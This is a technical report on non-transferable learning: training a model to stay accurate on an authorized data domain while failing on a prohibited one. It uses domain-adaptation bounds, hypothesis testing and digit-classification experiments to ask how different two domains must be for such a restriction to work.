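# Theoretical limits on allowing transfer to some domains while blocking it to others

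## What does it mean to let a model work in one domain and not in another?

A machine-learning model usually works at least a little on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. For example, a network trained to read handwritten digits can also read some of the numbers on house fronts. Researchers call this transfer, and for most of the field's history they have wanted more of it. Since 2021, a smaller group of researchers has worked on training that keeps a model accurate on the data its owner intends it for and makes it useless on some other data. This report calls such training a restriction.

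A restriction cannot always succeed. If the two kinds of data are the same, no model can do well on one and badly on the other, and if they are nearly the same, a large gap in performance seems unlikely. Most of the theory that makes this precise comes from domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained in one setting performs in another. Its founders wanted low error in both settings, so their results need some reworking to apply when the goal is low error in one and high error in the other.

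### Domains, errors and gaps

The running example uses two collections of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits in pale strokes on a plain dark background. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from Google Street View photographs, with varied colours, shadows and stray neighbouring digits. The task in both is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, define a domain as a distribution over inputs, which gives how likely each input is to occur, paired with a labelling function, which gives the correct answer for each input. The function can take fractional values for inputs whose labels vary, such as a scrawl that half of readers take for a 1 and half for a 7. Their motivating case is a spam filter that has learned from many people's mail and must work for a new user. The new user's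 mail is different, but people mostly agree on what counts as spam. Similarly, a 7 has the same label whether it is written on paper or fixed to a door, so the labelling function hardly changes between MNIST and SVHN, and nearly all the difference lies in the distribution of images.

The owner wants the model to work on the authorized domain, A, and to fail on the prohibited domain, B. Most papers call A the source and B the target.

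A hypothesis is any function from inputs to labels, such as a trained network. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of functions the learner can choose from, for instance all those a given network could compute with different weights. A restriction can fail because the domains overlap so much that no function could treat them differently, or because a suitable function exists but lies outside H.

For a yes-or-no task, Ben-David and colleagues define the error of a hypothesis h on a domain as the expected value of |h(x) − f(x)|, where f is the labelling function and x is drawn from the domain's distribution. When the task is to classify images of the ten digits, the error becomes the share of images the model mislabels.

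The natural ceiling for the error on B is chance level. With K equally common classes, random guessing is right 1/K of the time, so for digits an accuracy of 10%, or an error of 90%, means that the model's answers are no more useful than guesses. An accuracy of 0% would be a much weaker block, because the wrong answers could reveal the right ones. If a model answered every photographed digit with the next digit up, a user who noticed the pattern could subtract one and get every answer right. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey of the field by Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), describes a method that could have this problem, since it uses the correct label plus one as its training signal on B.

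The selectivity gap is the model's error on B minus its error on A. A model that classifies digits perfectly on A and guesses at random on B would have a gap of 90 percentage points.

### Why transfer happens anyway

Ordinary training already makes a model less accurate outside its training domain, but not by as much as an owner who wants to block transfer would choose. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image network on MNIST alone and measured 98.9% accuracy on MNIST and 33.3% on SVHN, a dataset of street numbers. Despite the 65.6-point gap, accuracy on SVHN was still more than three times chance level. A network trained on SVHN had more transfer left to block, with 89.5% accuracy on SVHN and 52.0% on MNIST.

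The gap can even be negative. Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST-M, which places the handwritten digits of MNIST on varied backgrounds. The network scored 91.3% on MNIST-M and 97.0% on plain MNIST, which it had not been trained on. The plain digits were easier to classify because the network had already learned to pick out digits from cluttered backgrounds.

This transfer needs no deliberate effort. The usual training objective counts only mistakes on A. Many functions fit A equally well, and the ones that gradient descent finds tend to rely on strokes, corners and closed loops, which photographs of digits also contain. Wang and colleagues' networks had a further advantage because they all started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

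Large language models may offer a more consequential example. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) raises the suspicion that most of the improvement came from direct reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. If so, the example would show ordinary learning rather than surprising transfer. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, whereas in the digits example it is known what went into the training.

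### Why an owner might want to block it

The original motive was commercial. Good models are expensive, and owners have had two main ways of protecting them. The first is a watermark, an unusual behaviour planted in the model so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy, but a thief can often remove it by retraining the model or pruning its weights. The second is encrypting the parameters with a secret key, which controls who can run the model but not what data they run it on. Wang and colleagues thought that control over the data was missing, and they called it applicability authorization.

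Developers may limit a model's use for reasons unrelated to theft. Wang and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and does not want it to work for teenagers.

Safety has since become the more pressing motive, especially for models whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that open models are getting better at hacking and that this poses a "persistent and irreversible" danger of misuse. Owners cannot recall weights that others have already copied, so they have to build any restriction into the weights before release.

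At least one large developer has tried something like this. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot reduced the cyber-offensive skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters, before publishing its weights. Moonshot removed security-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement-learning environments, aiming to leave general programming skill intact. In the terms above, A is ordinary programming and B is finding and exploiting flaws in software. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on the company's internal test, against 90.5% for a version without the filtering. By Moonshot's account, the filtered model still outperforms its predecessor. So most of the skill survived the removal. Perhaps the filter missed a lot of material, or perhaps someone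 who can program very well already has most of the skill needed to hack.

### Non-transferable learning

Leaving data out is a mild measure. Wang and colleagues proposed directly training the model to perform badly on B. They called this non-transferable learning, and the methods that followed have kept the name.

They split the network in two. The lower part, the feature extractor Φ, turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The upper part, the classifier Ω, turns the features into a digit. In their experiments Φ is a standard image network and Ω is three small layers on top. Training then minimizes this quantity:

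L = L(A) − min(β, α · L(B) · d), where d = min(β′, α′ · MMD)

L(A) measures how far the model's predictions on A are from the correct labels. Wang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If L(A) were its only term, the formula would describe ordinary supervised learning.

L(B) is the same measure on B, but it is subtracted, so training pushes it up. It has no upper limit, because a network can always become more confidently wrong. Without a cap, the optimizer could keep lowering L by making performance on B worse, even as performance on A collapsed. The cap β prevents this. Wang and colleagues set the scaling factor α to 0.1 and β to 1.0, so once αL(B) reaches 1.0, raising L(B) further no longer lowers L, and the optimizer can lower L only by reducing L(A).

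The factor d concerns the features. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two sets of points through the average similarity of pairs. Here the similarity of two feature lists z and z′ is exp(−‖z − z′‖²), which equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. MMD is then

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

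The distance between the two domains' features is zero when they have the same distribution and large when each domain forms a tight cluster far from the other. Training increases this distance, which pushes the features of handwritten and photographed digits apart.

The cap β′ on this term, also 1.0, has no effect at these settings because the scaled value can't exceed it. Each average lies between 0 and 1, so MMD in this form is at most 2, and with α′ at 0.1 the scaled value is at most 0.2. The experiments used five similarity functions of different widths, but even if their values were summed, MMD would be at most 10 and the scaled value at most 1.0.

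Wang and colleagues change the features as well as the answers because they worried that training on errors alone would change Ω and leave Φ mostly intact. The features of a photographed 7 would still clearly mark it as a 7, and a user with a few labelled photographs could recover the skill by retraining Ω. A more basic reason is that Ω receives only the features. If Φ gave handwritten and photographed 7s exactly the same features, Ω would have to give the same answer for both, so the model could not be right about one and wrong about the other. Any selectivity that doesn't already come from differences between the domains therefore requires some difference in the features. The formula fits this because it multiplies the errors on B by d, so those errors don't count while d is zero and the features have not begun to separate.

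The motivation that Wang and colleagues give comes from information bottleneck theory, an account of what a good internal representation keeps and discards. Write x for the input, y for its label, z for its features and n for the "nuisance", here simply which domain the input came from. The usual theory wants features that carry no information about n, so that the model works everywhere. Non-transferable learning wants them to carry as much as possible. The two parts of the objective correspond to the two sides of an inequality,

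I(z; x) − I(z; y | n) ≥ I(z; n),

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Raising the error on B lowers the information that the features carry about the labels, I(z; y | n), and so lifts the ceiling on I(z; n). A higher ceiling does not by itself raise what is under it, and the MMD term is there to do that. The proof that it does so assumes that each domain's features lie symmetrically around a centre, which nothing in the training enforces. It is best to take the argument as a reason for trying the method. Whether the method works is a matter for experiment, and on the running example it did: accuracy on the prohibited digits fell to 13.1% from MNIST to SVHN and to 9.5% from SVHN to MNIST, at a cost of about one point on the authorized ones.

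Later methods mostly keep the same general objective, which Hong and colleagues write as the loss on A minus a weight times the loss on B, but change how they worsen performance on B. Several train the model toward a specific wrong target instead of maximizing its loss. *SOPHON* (2024), for example, can train the model to spread its predictions evenly over all classes on B, aiming for chance-level accuracy. Hong and colleagues report that objectives with a specific target converge better.

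### When the owner does not know B

Everything so far assumes that the owner has samples of B to train against. Wang and colleagues call this the target-specified setting. It suits an owner who has one misuse in mind, and it can also be used to prove ownership. The owner adds a faint pattern to copies of the training images and uses those copies as B. The owner can then identify a stolen model by its failure on the patterned images, which an ordinary model classifies easily.

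In the source-only setting, the owner has only A and wants the model to fail on everything else. The formula still needs a B, so Wang and colleagues create one. They train a generator to imitate A, then push its output away from A by set amounts and in several directions, while a second network checks that each image still shows its intended digit. The resulting images, which lie close to A on several sides, stand in for B. The hope is that a model that fails on them will also fail on data further from A. This is a much stronger assumption than any in the target-specified setting, because the owner relies on the failure itself generalizing.

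Applicability authorization uses this setting but reverses the role of the stamp. Stamped images become A, while unstamped images and the manufactured neighbours become B, so only someone who can apply the stamp gets good answers.

### Users who query and users who retrain

What counts as success also depends on what the user can do. Some users can only query the model, sending an input and receiving an answer, as they would through a company's website. They can't change the weights, so the selectivity gap describes their situation well.

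Others can continue training the model on their own data, because they hold the weights or the owner sells them a fine-tuning service. *Training-time domain authorization could be helpful for safety*, an essay introducing a research programme on this problem, calls this case training-time authorization and the case where users cannot retrain inference-time authorization. Its central argument is that a model that behaves safely is still fundamentally unsafe if someone can easily train it to be unsafe. The essay adds that keeping the weights private does not remove the problem, since someone can steal them.

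*SOPHON* describes non-transferable learning as a special case of the harder problem of restricting a model against retraining, in which the "fine-tuning" leaves the model unchanged. A restriction that fails against a user who can only query the model therefore also fails against one who can retrain it. Success against queries gives little assurance of success against retraining, which restored some accuracy on B for all five methods that Hong and colleagues benchmarked.

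The difficulty of restricting a model depends on what data the retraining user has. Hong and colleagues separate users who have some of A, users who have labelled examples of B, and users who have unlabelled examples of B. Labelled examples of B are the most direct route, though a user with enough of them could ignore the restricted model and train a new one from scratch. Against such a user, an owner can hope to do little more than increase the effort required. Recent work on language models measures this effort. *DETER* (2026) suppresses a chosen capability during the model's initial training and reports how much fine-tuning compute an adversary needs to reach a given loss on the prohibited material. Immunization has a similar aim, which is to make a model slow to fine-tune for harmful tasks and easy to fine-tune for others.

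### How different is different enough?

If A and B have the same distribution and the same labelling function, every hypothesis has the same error on both, because error is an average over the distribution. For a user who can only query the model, the selectivity gap is therefore zero, however the model was trained.

Now suppose that the domains never overlap and that some function, called a domain detector, can always identify which one an image came from. The owner can build a restricted model by putting this detector in front of a good digit reader. The detector passes images from A to the reader and returns a random digit for images from B. The error on A stays the same and the error on B is 90%. This construction is enough, provided that H contains the combined function.

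Real pairs of domains lie somewhere between identical and completely different, and how alike they look doesn't reliably show how different they are. The stamp that Wang and colleagues put on MNIST images adds 20 to the red value of most pixels, on a scale that runs to 255. A person would call the stamped and unstamped digits the same pictures, and an ordinary network read both with 99.5% accuracy. After non-transferable learning, the network scored 98.9% on the plain images and 10.2% on the stamped ones. These domains were different enough for a restriction to work, but it is still unclear how different A and B must be in general, and how to measure that difference.

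## What do domain adaptation bounds say when they are read in reverse?

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David and colleagues prove that a model's error in a new domain can exceed its error in the old one by at most an amount that depends on the two domains, including how much they differ, and on the hypothesis class. For an owner who wants the model to fail on B, the same bound limits how badly it can fail.

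### The bound and its terms

For every function h in H,

error of h on B ≤ error of h on A + ½d + λ

where d is the HΔH-divergence between A and B, and λ is the joint error.

For each pair of functions from H, we can compare how often they disagree on inputs from A with how often they disagree on inputs from B. For example, if two digit readers disagree on 3% of handwritten digits and 10% of photographed ones, the difference is 0.07. The value of d is twice the largest absolute difference over all pairs in H, so it ranges from 0 to 2. HΔH is the collection of all sets on which two functions from H disagree.

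The distance d does not depend on the correct labels, but it depends heavily on H, so the same two domains can be close together for a simple model and far apart for a flexible one. If H contained only "always answer yes" and "always answer no", the two functions would disagree on every input from either domain, and d would be 0 for any pair of domains. If H contained every possible function, d would be twice the total variation distance, its maximum for a given pair. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example between these extremes, in which a linear classifier could not tell two intermingled sets of points apart but a nonlinear one did so fairly well.

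The joint error λ does depend on labels. Let h* be the function in H with the smallest sum of errors on A and B, and let λ be that sum. If λ is small, a single function in H does well on both domains.

### The proof

The proof compares h with h*. D(A) is how often they disagree on inputs from A, and D(B) is how often they disagree on inputs from B.

Suppose h is wrong about some input from B. Then either h* is wrong about it too, or the two functions disagree about it. So the error of h on B is at most D(B) plus the error of h* on B. Next, D(B) can exceed D(A) by at most ½d, because ½d is the largest such difference for any pair in H. Finally, when h and h* disagree about an input from A, at least one of them is wrong, so D(A) is at most the sum of their errors on A. Putting these together,

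error of h on B ≤ D(B) + error of h* on B

≤ D(A) + ½d + error of h* on B

≤ error of h on A + error of h* on A + ½d + error of h* on B.

The two errors of h* add up to λ, which gives the bound.

The first and last steps both use the triangle inequality, the rule that going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. Here the distance between two functions is how often they disagree. Ben-David and colleagues state the theorem for yes-or-no tasks, but these steps don't depend on there being only two answers, so the bound also holds for classifying ten digits.

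### Turning it round

Suppose the owner wants an error of at most α on A and at least τ on B. If some function in H achieves this, the bound gives τ ≤ α + ½d + λ, and therefore

d ≥ 2(τ − α − λ).

If the divergence is smaller than that, no function in H meets both targets, and no training method can find one.

For the digits, chance level means an error of 0.9. If the owner accepts an error of 0.05 on A, and the best joint function has errors adding up to 0.02, then d must be at least 2 × (0.9 − 0.05 − 0.02) = 1.66, out of a maximum of 2. This means some pair of functions in H must have disagreement rates on A and B that differ by at least 83 percentage points.

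In the proof, the restricted model and h* are such a pair. On A, both are nearly always right, so they disagree on at most 7% of inputs. On B, the restricted model is wrong at least 90% of the time and h* at most 2% of the time, so they disagree on at least 88%. Anyone with both models could run an image through both and guess that it came from B whenever the answers differed. So a strong restriction and a good unrestricted model together make a domain detector. The exact limit for users who only query the model comes from how well such a detector can work.

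The required divergence is smaller if the owner settles for a lower error on B. With the same α and λ, it falls to 0.86 for an error of 0.5, which is chance level in a yes-or-no task, and to 0.36 for an error of 0.25.

The inequality can also be applied to an existing restriction to find a lower bound on the divergence between the two domains. In the stamping experiment of Wang and colleagues, an ordinary network read plain and stamped digits with 99.5% accuracy, so λ was at most about 0.01. The restricted network had an error of 0.011 on the plain digits and 0.898 on the stamped ones. For the class of functions that the network could compute, the divergence between the two sets of images was therefore at least 2 × (0.898 − 0.011 − 0.01), or about 1.75, which is close to the maximum of 2.

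Going the other way, and proving in advance that a restriction is impossible, is much harder. The owner has to show that d is small, and has only samples to work from. Ben-David and colleagues allow for this by adding a term to the bound:

4 √( (2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is misleading, and V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that functions in H can label in every possible way. A linear classifier on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has V = 785. With 60,000 images from each domain and δ at 0.05, the extra term is about 2.2. Since ½d is never more than 1, a term that large makes the guarantee vacuous, and a deep network has a far larger V. The reversed bound explains what a successful restriction requires, but it can rarely be used to certify from data that a modern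 network cannot meet that requirement.

Meeting the requirement isn't enough either. Suppose H contains just two functions, one that reads every digit correctly and one that reads photographed digits correctly but gets every handwritten one wrong. They disagree on all of A and none of B, so d is 2, the maximum, and λ is 0 because the first function is perfect. But an owner who wants to allow handwriting and block photographs can't do it with this H, because both functions read the photographs. d doesn't reflect this because it is symmetric, so it is the same whichever domain the owner wants to block. A realistic network has a far richer H, which will often include the combination of a detector and a digit reader, but that has to be established separately from the bound.

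### Why small divergence is not the same as "too similar"

It would be natural to call two domains too similar when d is small. The joint error is the reason this is wrong.

Let A and B contain exactly the same images of digits. On A the correct answer is "yes" for even digits, and on B it is "yes" for odd ones. The inputs have the same distribution, so d is 0. But whatever a function answers for an image, it is right on one domain and wrong on the other, so its two errors always add up to 1, and λ is 1. The reversed bound then asks for a divergence of at least 2(τ − α − 1), which is never more than 0. Any model that is 95% accurate on A is 5% accurate on B without any special training. (As protection this is worthless, because a user can swap "yes" and "no".)

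This is consistent with the earlier point that identical domains allow no selectivity gap, because identical domains must match in both inputs and labels, and here the labels are opposite. Two domains are "too similar" when ½d + λ is less than τ − α, which requires both d and λ to be small.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a less artificial example. Points from the two domains alternate along a line from 0 to 1. All points from A are labelled 0, and all points from B are labelled 1. H contains only threshold functions, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only between their cut-offs, and that interval always contains nearly the same share of each domain's points. With 50 points in each domain, the counts in the interval differ by at most one, so the shares differ by at most 0.02 and d is 0.04.

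The labels, however, conflict. A threshold that gets many of B's points right must also get many of A's points wrong. The best joint threshold gets only one point of B right and none of A wrong, so λ is 0.98. The threshold at 0, which always answers 0, has no error on A and an error of 1 on B, which is exactly the maximum the bound allows (0 + 0.02 + 0.98). So the bound is sometimes exact, and a complete block can exist even when the divergence is close to zero.

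If H contains every function instead of only thresholds, some function labels both combs perfectly, so λ drops to 0. Some pair of functions also agrees on all of A and disagrees on all of B, so d rises to 2. The data are the same and ½d + λ is 1 in both cases, but the difference between the domains has moved from λ to d. This is a good reason to specify H when quoting either number.

A large λ can mean that the two domains require different answers, but it can also mean only that the task is too hard for H. If the labels in both domains were coin flips, every function would have an error of about one half on each, and λ would be about 1. That wouldn't help the owner, because no function would do well on A.

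In practice λ is often small, because an owner who wants to block a capability usually starts from a model that is already good at both A and B. The value of λ is at most the sum of that model's errors on A and B. When λ is small, the restriction has to rely almost entirely on d.

### Does enlarging the divergence cause failure?

Several methods of non-transferable learning push the features of the two domains apart, and the bound seems to justify this. Zeng and Lu (2022) make that argument explicitly in *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification*. They build a text classifier on BERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of features, and assume that the owner has no labels for B. Their training objective rewards three things: correct answers on A, the success of a small added classifier at telling from the features which domain a sentence came from, and a large MMD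 between the two sets of features, up to a cap.

They reason that this training barely changes error on A but greatly increases the divergence, which leads to "a much looser upper bound for the target error". They suggest that the looser bound may in turn lead to a large increase in error on B, and they treat this as a hypothesis to test by experiment. They report that their method raised error on A by 1% on average and increased the MMD tenfold, while performance on B became poor.

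The experiment may well be sound, but the argument isn't, because raising an upper bound on error allows the error to be high without making it high. The information-bottleneck argument of Wang and colleagues also relied on raising an upper bound, but their objective rewards errors on B directly as well. Zeng and Lu have no labels for B, so their objective contains no such reward and their method relies more on the argument.

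A model can keep its full accuracy on B and still score about as well on the training objective as a model that fails on B. Suppose we add one number to the output of a feature extractor that works well for both domains, 0 for sentences from A and 100 for sentences from B. The added classifier can now identify the domain perfectly, and the MMD is large because the features of the two domains are far apart. If the text classifier ignores the extra number, its accuracy on both domains stays the same.

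Another problem is that Zeng and Lu treat λ as a constant. For given domains and a given H, d is a property of the data, and training one model does not change it. It can change only if the bound is applied to the features, so that the extractor's output replaces the original inputs and H shrinks to the functions that the final classifier can compute. But λ must then be measured on the features too, and it changes as they do. In the construction with the extra number, λ stays small. In a model that really blocks B, it might stay small or grow, depending on whether the features still contain what is needed to label B.

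MMD is also a different quantity from d. Because d cannot exceed 2, it cannot increase tenfold if it starts above 0.2.

A likely reason the method worked is that the final classifier learned only from A. Once the extractor has moved B's features to a region with no examples from A, nothing in training determines the classifier's answers there, and they may be bad. This explanation depends on what gradient descent tends to do with unfamiliar inputs. It's plausible, and experiments can support it, but the adaptation bound doesn't imply it.

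### Failure without separation

Blocking transfer does not require pushing the features apart either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the features of the two domains coincide completely and the model still fails on B. The paper studies the opposite practice, common in domain adaptation, of making features from both domains look alike in the hope that a classifier trained on A will work on B.

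In their example, inputs from A are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for those above −½. Inputs from B are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for those below 1½. A function that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, labels every input correctly. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every number from A and subtracts 1 from every number from B, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no detector given only the features can tell them apart better than chance. But the correct label is now 1 in the upper half of that range for A and in the lower half for B. Any classifier's output at a given point is therefore right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its error rates on A and B always add up to 1.

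Training on A therefore blocks B completely, even though the feature divergence is zero. In the bound, aligning the features has reduced d to 0 and raised λ from 0 to 1. A low divergence between features is thus not evidence that a restriction has failed. The example does not show that similar domains can be blocked, because the original inputs were far apart and the extractor relied on that distance to move the two domains in opposite directions.

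The same idea would work for digits if an extractor gave each photographed digit the features of a randomly chosen handwritten digit. The MMD would be zero and accuracy on photographs would be 10%. Retraining the final classifier would not help, because the features would contain no information about the photographs' labels, whereas features that are merely far apart could still contain it.

Zhao and colleagues go on to prove a general result about domains whose labels occur with different frequencies. Let J(labels) be the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label frequencies on A and on B. This is a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let J(features) be the same distance between the two distributions of features. For a yes-or-no task, if J(labels) is at least as large as J(features), then

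error on A + error on B ≥ ½ (J(labels) − J(features))².

The reason is easiest to see when the features have the same distribution in both domains. The classifier's predictions depend only on the features, so it must predict "yes" equally often on A and on B. If "yes" is correct much more often in one domain, the classifier must make many errors in at least one of them. The full proof uses the triangle inequality again. The distance between A's labels and B's labels is at most the sum of the distance from A's labels to the predictions on A, the distance between the predictions on A and those on B, and the distance from the predictions on B to B's labels. Small errors would make the first and last of these distances small, and the middle one is at most J(features). So if J(labels) is much larger than J(features), the two errors cannot both be small.

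Suppose that 10% of user A's mail is spam and 90% of user B's is, and that the features don't reveal whose mail it is. J(labels) is then about 0.73, and the two errors must add up to at least 0.27. If error on A is 0.05, error on B is at least 0.22. Counting directly gives a much stronger result. A filter that is 95% accurate for A can flag at most 15% of A's mail. It flags the same share of B's mail, but 90% of that mail is spam, so it misclassifies at least 75% of B's mail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. In their example with the numbers on a line, the labels are evenly split in both domains, so the formula gives a lower limit of 0 when the two errors actually add up to 1.

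Unlike the Ben-David bound, this result is a lower limit on error, which an owner would need to guarantee a block. But it applies only to an unusual kind of restriction, in which the features hide the domain and the label frequencies differ between domains. Non-transferable learning usually increases J(features), and the result no longer applies once J(features) exceeds J(labels). For digit collections in which each digit is about equally common, J(labels) is close to zero, so the result can guarantee very little error. The result does not support the idea that separating features causes failure, since greater separation weakens the guarantee.

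The effect seems to appear in real training. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on the digit datasets MNIST, SVHN and USPS, whose label frequencies differ. Their method trains the feature extractor to make it hard for a second network to identify the domain. In the four pairings they plotted, accuracy on the new domain rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the original domain kept improving. This fits the theory, but it is a loose test because the theorem covers only two classes and does not predict the size of the decline. For an owner who wants to block transfer, a gradual decline also falls far short of reducing accuracy to chance.

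### When a learner cannot adapt

The Ben-David bound shows that small d and small λ together are enough for transfer. The impossibility theorems apply when only one of them is small. They cover any learner that uses labelled examples from A and unlabelled inputs from B to produce a classifier for B. They also assume covariate shift, which means that an input has the same correct label, or the same mixture of labels, in both domains. The interleaved combs satisfy this assumption, but the example with even and odd digits does not.

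Redko and colleagues state both theorems. In one, a wide range of hypothesis classes have domains with arbitrarily small λ on which learning can still fail. For any learner, however much data it receives, there is some way of labelling B that gives it an error of at least one half with a probability of at least one half. The other theorem is the same with d in place of λ. An error of one half is no better than flipping a coin in a yes-or-no task, so the learner may get nothing of value from A.

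The underlying reason is that the learner lacks information. Zhilin Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short argument for the simplest case, in which some inputs occur in B and never in A. Two versions of the task can have opposite labels on those inputs and agree everywhere else. The labelled examples from A and the unlabelled inputs from B are the same in both versions, so the learner must produce the same classifier for both. On the inputs that never occur in A, any prediction that is right in one version is wrong in the other.

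The theorems confirm that, for blocking, the definition of "too similar" must include both λ and d, because a small value of either one alone does not force a model to transfer. Redko and colleagues point out that when both are small, even the most straightforward learning algorithm succeeds. This is a problem for the owner, because any function in H that does well on A will then also do well on B, even if the owner trained it to fail there.

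When one of the terms is large, the theorems show that a learner may fail to adapt, but not that an owner can impose a restriction. In the theorems, the labelling of B is chosen after the learner, so as to defeat it. An owner faces one particular B with labels that are already settled, and needs H to contain a function that is accurate on A and inaccurate on that B. With the coin-flip labels, every learner fails on B, but every function also fails on A, so there is no restriction to impose. In the digits example, a good deal of an ordinary network's skill transferred from SVHN to MNIST, but non-transferable learning still brought accuracy on MNIST down to about chance level.

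The two claims also assume different information. The learner in the theorems has no labels from B, but an owner in the target-specified setting often has them and can use them to check whether the model is failing. This makes the owner's task easier than one might conclude from the theorems.

If a user also has labels from B, the theorems offer the owner no protection. Later work has the same limitation. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the amount of data a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of that data can be unlabelled inputs from B, which are often easy to collect. Such results describe how hard it is to work out the labels of B from the labels of A, which a user with labelled examples of B doesn't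 need to do.

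## How similar is too similar when users can only query the model?

The HΔH bound limits how badly a model can do on B, but it is often looser than necessary. An exact limit exists if users cannot retrain the model and the domains share one labelling function, so that an input has the same correct answer whichever domain it came from. Handwritten and photographed digits come close enough to meeting the second condition. The argument for the exact limit is derived from textbook results on hypothesis testing, not taken from the papers on non-transferable learning.

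### The exact limit

Let E be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. Because the domains share a labelling function, E is the same set for both. The model's error on A is A(E), the probability that an input from A falls in E, and its error on B is B(E). The selectivity gap is therefore

B(E) − A(E).

Training can change this gap only by changing E. If H contains every function, the owner can make E any set of inputs, because some function is wrong on exactly that set. The largest possible gap is then the total variation distance between A and B, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to a single set. The gap is largest when E is the set of inputs that are more likely under B than under A.

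Parts of this result have already been published. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a yes-or-no task, the gap is at most the total variation distance for any class of functions. Zhao and colleagues show that when the labelling functions agree, error on B is at most error on A plus a divergence, which equals the total variation distance when H is unrestricted.

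Noisy labels shrink the gap. If one in ten labels in a yes-or-no task is wrong at random, a correct answer disagrees with the label 10% of the time and an incorrect one 90% of the time, so the largest gap is only 0.8 times the total variation distance.

The largest gap may also be undesirable, because reaching it can require many errors on A. An owner would more naturally set a maximum tolerable error α on A, then choose E to maximize the error on B, B(E), while keeping A(E) at or below α.

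Statisticians solved this problem in 1933. Think of E as the set of inputs that a domain detector flags as coming from B. A(E) is then its false-alarm rate, and B(E) is its detection rate. Write a(x) and b(x) for how likely the input x is under each domain. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector flags the inputs whose likelihood ratio, b(x)/a(x), is above some threshold. As Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, no other score gives a higher detection rate at any false-alarm rate. So

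highest possible error on B = detection rate of the best domain detector with a false-alarm rate of α.

The proof is short. Let E* be the set where b(x) is more than t times a(x), with t chosen so that A(E*) = α, and let E be any other set with A(E) ≤ α. Inputs that are in E* but not in E have more than t times as much probability under B as under A. Inputs that are in E but not in E* have at most t times as much. Replacing E with E* therefore raises the error on B by at least t × (α − A(E)), which is never negative. In effect, the owner has a budget of α to spend on mistakes in A, and should spend it first on the inputs that give the most error on B for each unit of error on A. (If many inputs have the same ratio, the model may have to flag some of them at random to use up the budget exactly.)

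The same mathematics is central to differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics with enough random noise that no one can tell whether a particular person's record was included. An attacker sees the published output and tries to tell whether it came from the distribution with that record or the one without it. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes the attacker's options with a trade-off function, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections for each false-alarm rate. One minus this function is the highest error that a restriction can reach on B. An owner who wants to block B needs the two distributions to be easy to tell apart, which is the opposite of what privacy engineers want.

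The limit, like the HΔH bound, can be applied to a restriction that already works. In Wang and colleagues' stamping experiment, it implies that the total variation distance between plain and stamped digits is at least 0.887.

Nobody can write down a(x) and b(x) for photographs, so an owner might use the model's own uncertainty to detect the domain instead. Even a good measure of what the model doesn't know can be a poor domain detector. A network trained on handwriting should be unsure about photographs, but the likelihood ratio does not depend on how hard an input is to label. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty and found that they ranked quite differently at spotting inputs from another distribution than at spotting inputs on which the model does worse than the best possible predictor.

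### Two bell curves

The limit is easy to calculate when each input is a single number. Let inputs from A follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let inputs from B follow the same curve moved to the right by δ. The likelihood ratio rises with x, so the best detector flags everything above a cut-off. If the owner accepts an error of 0.05 on A, the cut-off is 1.645, because 5% of A lies above it. The share of B above the cut-off is

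highest error on B = Φ(δ − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Dong and colleagues give the equivalent formula for missed detections. The table compares this exact limit with the looser one that comes from adding α to the total variation distance.

| Separation δ | Total variation distance | α + total variation | Exact highest error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
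| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

At δ = 1, the model must still be right on at least 74% of B, however the owner trains it, but at δ = 3 it can be wrong on nearly all of B. Dong and colleagues regard a separation of 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private. Larger separations are worse for privacy but better for an owner who wants the model to fail on B.

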